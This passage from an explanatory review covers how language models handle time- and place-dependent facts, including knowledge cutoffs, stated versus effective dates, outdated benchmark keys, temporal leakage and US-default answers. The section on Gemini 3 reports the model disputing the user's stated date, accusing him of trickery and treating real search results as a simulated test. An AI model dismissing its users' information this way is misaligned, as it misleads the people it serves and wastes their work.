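Hossain and colleagues also tried a more general edit. They averaged the change that a date makes to the activations over many conflicts, then added the average to runs on plain questions. This put the newer name ahead in 29% to 62% of conflicts, compared with 18% to 31% for a random change of the same size. The gap is wide for the larger Qwen model (62% against 18%) but narrow for Mistral (29% against 24%). The number of answers flipped by random changes again suggests that many conflicts are near ties.

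Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, looked for the parts of a model that respond to dates. A transcoder is an add-on network that imitates one component of a layer but splits its work into many features, few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature responds to. In Google's small Gemma 2 2B, some features respond to years in general, such as four-digit numbers beginning with 20, and others to a single year. A third group links periods to what happened in them. One of its features responds to text about the coronavirus pandemic and another to the names of politicians and celebrities. A mention of the pandemic may therefore help the model place a question in time, much as "2020" does.

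To test whether the general year features matter, Govindan and colleagues reversed the sign of all 31 of them while the model answered questions about 2020. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the answer the model normally gives when the question names the year. The score fell from 0.91 to 0.38, compared with a fall to 0.74 when they reversed 31 random features. The answers became more like those the model gives to undated questions, but more of them also fit neither kind of question, so reversing the features damaged recall as well.

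Setting the date by changing the model's internal activations worked less well. Govindan and colleagues amplified about 40 features for a chosen year while the model read a question that didn't mention a year. For 2020, this raised the overlap score from 0.07 to 0.18, compared with 0.35 when the question named the year. For 2024, the score hardly changed. The largest of their three models has 4 billion weights, and nobody has produced a comparable map for a leading model.

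Walters and colleagues compared how the outdated and current answers scored at each layer of three open models. Their prompts stated a footballer's old club as a fact and then supplied his current Wikipedia page, which names the new one. When Qwen3-8B answered incorrectly, the new club often scored higher early in the upper layers, but the old club scored higher in the final ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed the same reversal, while in Gemma-4-31B the old club scored higher throughout. Because the prompt named the old club, these results do not isolate the influence of memory. They are consistent with the patching results, which also place the decision in the late layers.

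It is unclear whether facts that change often are especially hard to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reviews experiments with *DynamicQA*, a 2024 test set that includes such facts. In those experiments, how changeable a fact is was the best predictor of whether a model would resist new text in its prompt. According to *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026), an earlier study with another test set, *MuLan*, reached a conflicting conclusion.

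### Conflicts are hard to detect in advance

In these experiments the researchers used both names and the date of the change, information that a deployed system does not have. Hossain and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to recognize conflicts from the activations on the plain question alone. The probability that it ranked a randomly chosen conflict above a randomly chosen other question was between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. At the setting they used for their main comparison, it detected 3% to 23% of the conflicts.

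An earlier version scored higher because records about the same country or company appeared in both the training and the test data. When the researchers removed this overlap, the score fell for all four models, from 0.60 to 0.47 for the smallest but only from 0.69 to 0.66 for Mistral.

The facts in conflict were rarely the same across the four models. In 1,287 records, adding a date moved the newer name ahead of the older one for at least one model, but this happened for all four models in only 6 records. A list of such facts for one model would therefore be of little use for another.

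### From small base models to chatbots

Users see a model's written answer, not which of two names the model assigns a higher probability. When Hossain and colleagues let the models write freely, many answers contained no name, for example "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." With the date prefix, the newer name appeared in 1% to 15% of answers. The larger Qwen model gave the newer name in 21% of answers without the prefix and 15% with it.

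This is partly a weakness of base models, which only continue text. Post-training also changes how a model handles dates. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B could place a fact in time without a single error about nine times as often as the base version. The rates of 4% to 10% therefore can't be used as estimates for ChatGPT or Claude. But those models can also give an older answer when the newer fact is in their weights, because they too are trained on text from many years.

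Larger models might even have more such conflicts, since a model must have learned the newer fact before the older one can override it. The share of conflicts rose from 4.1% to 10.3% across the four models, and the share of facts they could recover rose too. But the models differ in training data and cutoff as well as size, and four models are too few to separate these influences.

A single model can also be up to date on one subject and years behind on another. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a test in which models answered questions about the most recent instance of 18 recurring events, such as which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics. No model's answers all pointed to the same year.

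### Right answers with wrong dates

If models stored facts with reliable start and end dates, a date in the question would settle most conflicts. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* shows that they are far from doing so. For each of 2,003 well-known facts, it compares an average of 11 correct dates with 74 incorrect ones. Google's gemma-2-27b-it, the most reliable of the 18 models, preferred the correct date in every comparison for only 6% of the facts. Most of the others did so for no more than 2%.

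That standard is strict, because a model fails if it makes one error in a long series of comparisons. The size of the errors is more informative. Even when a model got at least 95% of the comparisons for a fact right, 9% of the wrong dates it preferred were at least three validity periods away from the middle of the correct period. For Obama's eight years in office, that would mean a date before 1989 or after 2037.

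Irrelevant detail in a date also causes models to make errors. If a fact is wrong for all of 1998, it is also wrong for November 1998. Yet among the five most reliable models, a model that made no errors on a fact at one level of precision, such as whole years, still made errors on it at another level, such as months or days, in 38% of cases.

A model can give a correct answer without knowing when that answer became true. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore graded the dates that models gave as well as their answers. In one of their examples, a model correctly names the king of Sweden but gets the start of his reign wrong. He has been king since 1973, so almost every web page about who is king of Sweden names him, and a model can name him too without any sense of time.

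Eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, answered questions about current facts drawn from Wikipedia. On average, 56.9% of the answers were correct, but only 35.2% were correct and came with the right dates. More than a third of the correct answers therefore lacked the right dates. GPT-4o scored highest on answers alone, at 73.9%, but fell to 48.8% when the dates also had to be right, behind Llama-3.1-70B at 56.7%.

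The gap was wider for questions about same-sex marriage laws, where the average fell from 83.5% to 40.7%. Another language model graded the dates, and it was right in 91% of the cases that people checked, so grading errors cannot explain gaps of this size. A wrong date does not prove that the model guessed the answer, but it does mean that the model could not have used the date to work out whether the answer was still valid.

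Kim and colleagues also gave the models the relevant database entries and asked questions with conditions on when a term began or ended. The models tended to handle conditions on the start better than conditions on the end. Spotting outdated facts requires the weaker skill, since the end date shows that a fact has expired.

### Outdated answer keys

All these scores depend on answer keys, which can also become outdated. In SelfAware, a test set from 2023, the key gives "China" as the most populous country in the world, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took questions whose answers can change from five popular test sets and compared the keys with answers from the web as of July 2025. The key differed from the web answer for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions, 28% in SelfAware, 37% in both TriviaQA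 and TruthfulQA, and 64% in BoolQ.

The figure for BoolQ is doubtful. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guesses would match the answer key about half the time. Some of the disagreement must come from errors in the search procedure, which gave the right answer in about 90% of the cases that people checked, or from errors in matching the answers. The lower figures for the other datasets are more plausible, though they contain some of the same errors.

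Jiang and colleagues then counted how often a model's answer matched the web but not the answer key, so that a current answer was marked wrong. Across eight models, this happened on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. GPT-4o-mini was among the worst affected, at 17% to 24%, because it gave up-to-date answers more often. An outdated answer key can therefore understate the accuracy of a model with more current knowledge.

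Some test sets also supply a passage to read, which is as old as the answer key. Without the BoolQ passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the web 2.7 percentage points more often than with the key. When it was given the passages, it agreed with the web 12.2 points less often than with the key. The passages moved the model towards the older answers, which were scored as correct.

New test sets have the same problem. Hu and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that some answers marked wrong were right, and the answer key was wrong. In 76% of these faulty entries, the correct answer had changed since the key was written. In another 10%, the page cited as evidence no longer supported the key's answer.

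One way to keep a test's answer key from going out of date is to remove questions whose answers change over time. *Shared Doubt* (2026) uses a language model to screen a set of questions from around 2019, asking whether each answer would have been the same in 2015, 2019 and 2024. This makes the answer key more reliable, but the test can no longer show whether a model gives outdated answers. Kim and colleagues instead keep questions with changing answers and generate them from a database that records a start and an end date for every fact. When a new person takes office, someone adds a row to the database, and the software produces a new answer key.

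## Does a model know today's date?

A database can record that one person's term of office ended in March and another's began in April, but a program also needs today's date to name the current officeholder. An ordinary program reads the date from the computer's clock. A language model has no clock, and its training text can't supply the date because people start using the model only after that text has been collected.

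The delay can exceed a year, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppose that a developer releases a model 6 months after its cutoff, and that people use it at a steady rate for the next 18 months. The average question then arrives

6 + 18/2 = 15 months

after the cutoff, and two thirds of all questions arrive more than a year after it.

A model could learn to allow for this delay. Its training data include the cutoffs and release dates of earlier models, so a well-informed guess at today's date would be a year or so after the latest events in the data. But next-word prediction doesn't teach a model to guess this way. Every document in the data was written before the cutoff, so a model that gives the year those writers would have given will always place the present too early.

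The alternative is to tell the model the date. In June 2025, tanaikech asked Google's Gemini for the date through several interfaces (*importance of time information in gemini and current time handling*, 2025). Gemini gave the right date where the software had supplied it. Through the other interfaces, it replied that it had no built-in clock and could only report its knowledge cutoff.

### The year implied by verb tense

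Writers rarely mention today's date, but they choose their tenses by it. Someone who writes "In 1960 there was" is writing after 1960. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* uses this habit to find out where a model places the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* gives a model the words "In 1960 there", or the same words with another year, and compares the probabilities of the possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past, and "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. The associative current year is the first year for which

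P(past | "In [year] there") < P(present or future | "In [year] there")

Across 13 base models, the year the prompt gave differed from the year the pre-training data ended by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to nine months. More than half of that error came from one model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2-7B, for which the prompt with a month gave January 2029, five years too late.

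The averaging formula suggests why the method works and why it often gives a year that is slightly too early. Suppose a model's data end in December 2023. Writers had eight years to write about 2015 after it ended, so most sentences about it are in the past tense. They had only one year to do the same for 2022, and many others wrote about 2022 before or during the year. If 60 sentences about 2022 use the present or future tense and 40 use the past, a model will treat 2022 as not yet over. The method did give 2022 for the three Llama models in the test, whose data end in December 2023.

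OLMo2's training data are public, so the researchers could also count tenses in the data. The current year implied by counts of the exact phrase was 2020 in a sample from the first stage of pre-training and 2024 in a sample from the second. The year implied by OLMo2-7B itself moved from 2022 to 2024 between the same stages.

The models have learned to link year numbers with verb forms, which is much less than a general sense of the present. The link did not extend to events or facts. OLMo2 models with data up to 2023 still favored the past tense after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026. On the study's questions about recurring events, the base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4% of the prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%.

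In OLMo2-7B, the researchers also found a single direction in the activations that controls the tense. Copying its value from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another changed "was" to "will" or the reverse. In the early layers, this worked even when the value came from a number in a sum, such as 1789 in "999 − 1 + 1789 is".

### The year a model states

The researchers also asked for the year directly, with ten prompts such as "Today, the year is", and called the average answer the declarative current year. Before post-training, answers from the smaller OLMo2 model, which has 1 billion weights, averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and their average probability was only about 6%. After the first step of post-training, all ten prompts produced 2023, and the average probability rose to 60%.

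Two further experiments separate the causes of this change. In one, the researchers removed every post-training example that contained a number of 1,000 or more, about a quarter of the total. The model still gave a consistent answer, but that answer was 2021, with a probability of only 19%. In the other, they kept the examples but added 200 to every number from 1,000 to 9,999, and the model then gave the year as 2223. So practice in following instructions makes the answer consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year the model gives. A developer who reuses old examples for a new model may therefore pass on an old date.

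### Attempts to change the year

A model's built-in year is always out of date, so developers have to replace it, most simply with a sentence in the system prompt. The researchers tried "The current year is [year]" with all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. They used a version of the small OLMo2 model that had seen such a sentence, with the year 2023, throughout its post-training. The year the model stated matched the prompt exactly in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7%. Without that sentence in post-training, the rates were 50.7% and 1.4%. Across all the prompts, the verb tenses never implied a year before 2019 or after 2030.

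The table gives the same two rates for newer models from Google (Gemma) and Alibaba (Qwen), which had no extra training for the test.

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Verb tense matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
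| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Size alone does not explain these results. The largest Gemma model did far worse than the next largest at stating the year, and two Qwen models always stated the right year but almost never adjusted their tenses. Some failures may be reasonable, since a model that rejects the claim that the year is 1912 fails the test.

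The other methods each moved only one of the two years reliably. When the researchers shifted all the years in the post-training examples, the stated year came within one year of all eight targets. The year implied by the model's tense matched exactly only for 2029. It came close for 2041, but for the 2223 target it was still 2022. The researchers then edited the weights directly. An edit aimed at the sentence "The current year is" moved the stated year to every target but left the implied year between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at the link between years and tenses brought the implied year within six years of every target, but the model still stated the year as 2022 or 2023.

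These results matter less for everyday use than the 1.7% suggests. Most of the 351 target years are decades or centuries away, whereas a developer usually needs to move the date forward by a year or two. The sentence in the system prompt did shift the tense correctly for one target year fairly close to the cutoff, 2029. The experiments also did not measure whether a wrong tense leads to wrong facts. The most likely visible effect is that a model correctly states that it is 2026 and then writes "In 2025 there will be an election."

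### Three different cutoff dates

The knowledge cutoff that a developer publishes, the one that tests reveal (the effective cutoff) and the one that the model gives when asked often differ. So a model that can't tell today's date may also misreport where its knowledge ends, which would help users know what to check.

*Dated Data* (2024), by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, presents an early method for measuring a model's effective cutoff. The researchers measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text, on versions of the same documents from different months. They took the month whose versions the model predicted best as its effective cutoff. This was often well before the stated cutoff. They traced the difference to old material in web crawls and to duplicates that developers had failed to remove.

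For OLMo2-7B, whose training data end in December 2023, the perplexity method gives September 2018, while the verb-tense test gives 2024. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* treats the perplexity method's larger gap from the end of the data as an error. This is a little unfair, because the two methods measure different things. A model may be trained on plenty of text from 2023 and still predict the 2018 version of an encyclopedia article best.

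Measuring perplexity also requires access to a model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. They chose questions that nobody could have answered before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. The researchers used a statistical procedure to look for dates at which a model's scores dropped abruptly. Here are the results for seven of the models.

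| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Measured drops | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | October or November 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | November 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
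| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 | April 2025 |

xAI's Grok-4 answered questions about most of 2024 well, with an average score of 1.67 for events up to November, but it gave a cutoff about a year too early. Most of the models in the study gave a date earlier than their last measured drop. The experiments on the stated year suggest that this is likely because a model learns what to say about itself from examples and web text, which may describe an older system. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, which was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The web contains many copies of ChatGPT's statements about that date.

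Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 for events before February 2023 to 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and to 0.05 for events after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops reflect separate phases of training. But more than a dozen models from nine companies had a drop at February 2023, and so many companies probably didn't end a phase of training at the same time. A shared cause seems more plausible, such as harder questions from that month on, or less text on the web about later events.

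Models also differ in how often they decline to answer questions about events after their knowledge ends. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after its last drop in performance, while gpt-oss-120b declined only 32%. The small Gemma 3 4B declined 13%, so users would have received mostly wrong answers from it with no warning.

### What models know and what they say they know

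A model that gives the wrong cutoff might still recognize whether it knows the answer to a particular question. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a view to backtesting, the practice of trying out forecasting methods on past data. If a model was trained on last year's share prices, its "forecasts" of them don't show that it can predict prices.

The test uses 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including monthly inflation figures, month-end share prices and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. In one prompt, the model chooses among four possible values, or three outcomes for an interest-rate decision. In another, every value appears twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with a statement that it doesn't know and is guessing.

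Economic figures often barely change from month to month, so a model could score well by repeating an old figure. Qian and colleagues therefore measured accuracy only on the 1,007 numerical facts where last month's figure leads to the wrong choice, plus the 333 interest-rate decisions. "Unchanged" was the right answer for 78% of those decisions, so the researchers weighted rises, cuts and unchanged rates equally. With these controls, random guessing would score about 27%.

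GPT-5 scored 76% but reported knowing only 38% of the facts in the full set. Among the facts it reported not knowing, it still chose correctly 61% of the time. For example, it reported not knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then gave $55.51 as its guess, which was correct to the cent. The gap was widest for share prices, where it chose correctly 59% of the time but reported knowing the answer only 5% of the time. Two small Qwen models instead overclaimed, reporting that they knew about 70% of the facts when their accuracy was only 36% to 37%.

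Someone who can pick the right price out of four but has little confidence in the choice may reasonably say "I don't know", so GPT-5's answers do not necessarily show a failure of self-knowledge. Its claims are also somewhat informative, since it was right about 95% of the facts it claimed to know. But "I don't know" does not prove that the answer was missing from a model's training data.

Qian and colleagues also measured how far models' knowledge extends in time and how far the models claim it extends. For GPT-5, both ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance for the period after mid-2021, but it claimed knowledge up to early 2023. Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023, and in the news test by Pęzik and colleagues, its last drop in performance was for news from September 2023.

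So a single model can have effective cutoffs two years apart, depending on the subject. This is plausible because about ten outlets covered each news story in *LLMLagBench*, while few web pages repeat an exchange rate for a particular month. A single cutoff date, even an accurate one, doesn't show how much the model learned about the last few years before it.

### Asking a model to answer from the past

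Historians and investors sometimes want a model to answer as if it were still, say, 2015, and to ignore everything it has read about later years. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, a 2025 paper by Gao and colleagues, is about whether a prompt can make a model do this. Later experiments found that a prompt changes what models say about their knowledge more reliably than it stops them from using what they know about later years.

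Qian and colleagues added a date to their prompts, for instance "Assume that today is May 31, 2023", and asked for a prediction of the next month's figure. The rate at which GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome already fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. It again gave $55.51 for Intel, this time as a prediction. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B responded in the same way, while DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed prior knowledge somewhat more often. In a simulated backtest, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time within the period its training data covered and 39% of the time after it. An investor who looked only at the earlier period would overestimate GPT-5's forecasting skill, because its apparent skill there was mostly memory.

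*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of telling a model to ignore information from after a given date. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both worked better before the question than after it. All the versions set the same limit, so a model that checked each fact against the date would have done equally well with all of them.

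Current models still often use knowledge from after the date they are given. In one test, Ding and colleagues asked about the outcome of an event and set the date 1, 14 or 30 days before it. They counted a correct answer as leakage, meaning that the model had used later knowledge.

| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
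| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |

Ding and colleagues conclude from the high rates in the first column that models have trouble with events close to the limit. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that people can often foresee an outcome the day before, and this test counts a good forecast as leakage. That explanation doesn't fit Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate barely fell when the event was a month away.

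Ding and colleagues then trained two Qwen models to criticize answers. GPT-5.4 wrote the training examples, which point out facts in an answer that nobody could have known at the given date and explain why. The smaller model, with 7 billion weights, leaked on 76.8% of the questions about outcomes before this training and on 0.8% afterwards. Training on good answers alone reduced the rate only to 35.5%.

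A second test, with Wikipedia-style descriptions, is more informative, because a model could avoid leaks in the first by declining every question about an outcome. In the second test, training reduced the share of claims from after the limit from 21.8% to 14.0% and raised the accuracy of the claims from 61.7% to 66.2%.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

A widely reported case involved Gemini 3, which Google released on 18 November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had tried it a day earlier, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). When he told the model that it was 2025, it generated replies that disputed the date and accused him of trying to trick it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's pre-training data ended in 2024 and that it initially had no internet connection. Once it had internet access,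 its output agreed that it was 2025 and included an apology. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes its reply: "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now."

In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports the same behavior in the previous model, which gave the correct date in Google's consumer app but repeatedly gave May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. After a long argument, another user got it to agree that he was sending it messages from the future.

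Access to the web did not fully solve the problem. In February 2026, a user published excerpts from the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro writes before it answers. The user had asked who led the US Department of War, and the search results named Pete Hegseth. The reasoning described these results as possible satire or an alternate reality because they were dated 2026, but the final answer was correct. For a question about the vice president, the reasoning described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and the current date in the prompt as further evidence of a test. For a question about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the reasoning discussed whether the user wanted predictions or fiction.

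The training data may explain this. In text written before 2025, a news report dated 2026 is always fiction, a forecast or a made-up example. To a model trained on such text, real news from 2026 looks like one of these. The prompt's date and the search results do not help as much as they should, because a made-up scenario would contain them too. The model needs to learn that people will use it long after its training data end and that real documents from that period will look strange to it.

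According to the user, the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main problem was wasted reasoning. The problem can be worse when the model does not search. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes how a Gemini coding agent offered to add references about a war to a website. The links it added did not work, and the agent's explanation was that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. When the same user asked Gemini's consumer app, it found current, working links.

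There is little evidence about how much later models have improved. In *プロンプト設計戦略*, a Japanese version of its guide to writing prompts, Google advises developers to remind Gemini 3 Flash, a model in the same family, that it is 2026 and that its knowledge ends in January 2025. This suggests that supplying the date without such a reminder was not always enough. In the test with past dates, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reliably limit itself to what people knew at a given date, but that test did not measure whether it accepts today's date.

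### Time that passes during a conversation

A model that is given the right date at the start of a conversation may still be unable to tell how much time has passed since then. Suppose a user asks how long bread dough should rise, and the model answers two hours. The user then types "What do I do now?", either ten minutes later or the next morning. If the software passes on only the words, the model receives the same text in both cases and can't tell which it is.

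Sometimes the user's words reveal the delay, as in "Good morning, the dough is huge". Otherwise the software has to supply the time. A date in the system prompt is not enough for the bread, because it doesn't give the hour. If the software writes the date only once, at the start of the conversation, it will also be wrong when the user returns a week later. A time stamp on every message would give the model the information it needs, but the model would still have to compare the stamps and notice that the dough has been rising for too long.

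## What happens when the answer depends on who asks and where?

A time stamp shows a model when a user is writing, but not where. Suppose the user asks, "What is the legal drinking age?" without naming a country. The answer is 18 in the United Kingdom, 19 in some Canadian provinces and 21 in the United States. The answer "18" would be correct for a user in London but would mislead a 19-year-old in Chicago, who cannot legally buy a beer there.

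Each of the three answers is true somewhere, so checking them against a reliable source would not show which one to give. Even a model that has learned every country's drinking age still has to pick one. By the averaging formula, it will favor the countries that produced the most text, wherever the user lives.

### How common such questions are

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) was the first study of how question-answering systems handle questions that leave out the time or place. Three people judged whether the answer to each question in several existing test sets depends on when or where someone asks it, choosing yes, maybe or no. A question counted as dependent if at least two chose yes. Roughly 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a standard set of questions that people had typed into Google, met this criterion.

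Most of those questions depended on time. Questions that depend on place are scarce in such sets because the sets' creators often throw them out when annotators can't agree on which place the asker meant. Zhang and Choi therefore made their own by deleting the place from questions that named one. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 for the United States and 1 October 1996 for Nigeria.

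They tried these questions on two systems of the time, one that answered from its weights and one that first looked up passages in Wikipedia. When the question didn't name a place, the Wikipedia system gave the right answer for the place being tested on only 6.1% of questions. But 22.6% of its answers were right for at least one of the places the annotators had listed, so most of its correct answers were for a different place. It did best when the intended place was the United States (23.8%), followed by India (10.0%), though these figures are based on only 42 and 20 questions.

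Adding the place to the question helped, but less so for places that rarely appeared in the data. The system without Wikipedia then scored 19.2% for common places and 9.2% for rare ones, while the system with Wikipedia scored 27.5% and 22.1%. These scores are low partly because an answer had to match the key almost word for word; Zhang and Choi themselves scored only 34%.

A later count by Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, uses a broader definition that also includes unclear names and standards. The title question leaves open which championship, which year and what "richest" means. GPT-4o answered "Leicester City", which has played in England's second division, the Championship, but the answer key has Manchester City. A language model used as a classifier marked between 16% and 53% of the questions in four test sets as underspecified.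 These shares are rough because about a quarter of the classifier's labels were wrong in testing.

Huang and colleagues then had another model add the missing details. GPT-4o's score on the underspecified questions from one set rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. This is an upper limit on what better wording could achieve, because the model that rewrote the questions had seen the expected answers, whereas an assistant doesn't know which answer a real user is looking for.

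### The countries that models assume

For Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, the missing place is a way to find out what models assume. They put 44 questions to 32 models in 12 languages, without naming a country, and compared the replies with correct answers for 49 places. Some US answers are also correct elsewhere. Indonesia's drinking age is 21 too, for instance, so "21" in reply to a question in Indonesian is no evidence of a US default. They therefore measured

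US bias = share of replies that include the US answer − share expected from such overlaps

In the 11 languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of replies on average, compared with an expected 26%. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

The 50% includes many harmless replies. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one without being asked. In another 8.7%, the language had several possible local answers and the model chose the one that matches the US. One model answered "911" when asked in Spanish for the emergency number, which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain, where people dial 112. The American answer replaced the local one in 6.5% of replies. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave 17 September 1787, the date of the US constitution.

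Post-training increased the US bias in every model family that Mor-Lan and colleagues could compare before and after. Post-trained models list more possible answers, and the American one is usually among them. Listing more answers also reduced the imbalance between countries that share a language, although the models still favored large countries. In Spanish, they favored answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina over those for Honduras and Bolivia. In English, they underrepresented Australia, New Zealand and South Africa.

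Naming the country fixes most errors but not all. Among models that correctly answered more than 70% of questions that named the country, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of American answers among their mistakes.

### The language of the question as a clue

A model could use the language of a question to guess the country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested this with 60 topics in law and public administration, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". They gave each topic to seven models in English and in Chinese, and a bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each answer described. The table shows the results without a system prompt. In the remaining few percent of cases, the model described another country's rules or did not answer.

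| Models from | Language | US rules | Chinese rules | Several countries | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| United States | Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 7.5% | 48.8% |
| China | English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 61.1% | 13.3% |
| China | Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 18.9% | 17.8% |

The language of the question affected the answers more than the developer's country did. All seven models described Chinese rules more often for questions in Chinese, and US rules more often for questions in English. When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of the answers in English described US rules and 53.3% of those in Chinese described Chinese rules. An instruction to be brief and decisive can therefore lead a model to guess the country instead of giving a cautious comparison.

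China is a reasonable guess for where someone asking a question in Chinese lives, since most people who write Chinese live there. The guess is wrong for a Chinese student in Germany who asks in Chinese about German health insurance. The US is a worse guess for English, because most people who use English live elsewhere. Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season about Canadian accountants who had to correct AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to their clients.

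The topics in this test were short noun phrases that read like encyclopedia titles, which may lead models to give overviews. Someone who asks "Do I get benefits if I quit?" might receive a different mix of answers. However, *LUCid* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, also found Western defaults with more personal questions. When the models had no information about the user, most answers to location-sensitive questions defaulted to a Western setting.

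### Software versions, units and health

Besides place, other facts about a user can change an answer, such as which software version they have. In the programming language Python, `5 / 2` gives 2 in version 2 and 2.5 in version 3. A programmer who asks why an average comes out too low therefore needs a different answer depending on the version, even though both versions are well documented. The same applies to the PyTorch commands in the research on outdated code. The newer command is better advice for most people, but it produces an error if the installed library is too old.

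Code often contains clues to the version it was written for. For example, `print "hello"`, without parentheses, works only in Python 2. A coding agent can also open the file that lists a project's library versions. In a chat window, the user has to supply the version, and beginners may not know that it matters.

Units cause similar errors. A gallon is about 3.8 liters in the United States and 4.5 in Britain, so a car that does 30 miles per gallon uses 7.8 liters per 100 kilometers if the gallons are American and 9.4 if they are British. A user who asks about the car's fuel consumption may give no hint of which gallon they mean.

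A wrong assumption about health can do more harm. "How much ibuprofen can I take?" has a standard answer for a healthy adult, but a child's dose depends on weight, and doctors advise against the drug late in pregnancy. The standard answer suits most people who ask, but those it endangers may not know they should have mentioned their condition. The tests of which country a model assumes do not show how often models make this mistake, since a model can overuse American answers and still be careful about medicines.

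### Training on news with its place attached

Even when the user's country is available to a model, the model still has to connect it with the right fact, which is harder to learn from training text with its origin removed. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested a remedy called metadata conditioning, which means training a model on documents preceded by facts about them. They trained small models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. In one version of the data, every article began with its web address, country and continent. The other version had the same articles without these lines.

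The test consists of 1,700 questions, each paired with two countries that have different answers. One question is which department people usually cite for census releases and official population statistics. In Sri Lanka it is the Department of Census and Statistics, and in India it is the Office of the Registrar General and Census Commissioner. The researchers asked a model the question twice, once with each country stated above it. The model passed if it scored the Sri Lankan answer higher when Sri Lanka was stated and the Indian answer higher when India was stated. A model that always prefers the Indian office would be right half the time under ordinary scoring but would fail this test.

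Both versions received the country during the test, so the comparison shows whether training had taught them to use it.

| Model size | Trained without metadata | Trained with metadata |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion weights | 21.4% | 24.1% |

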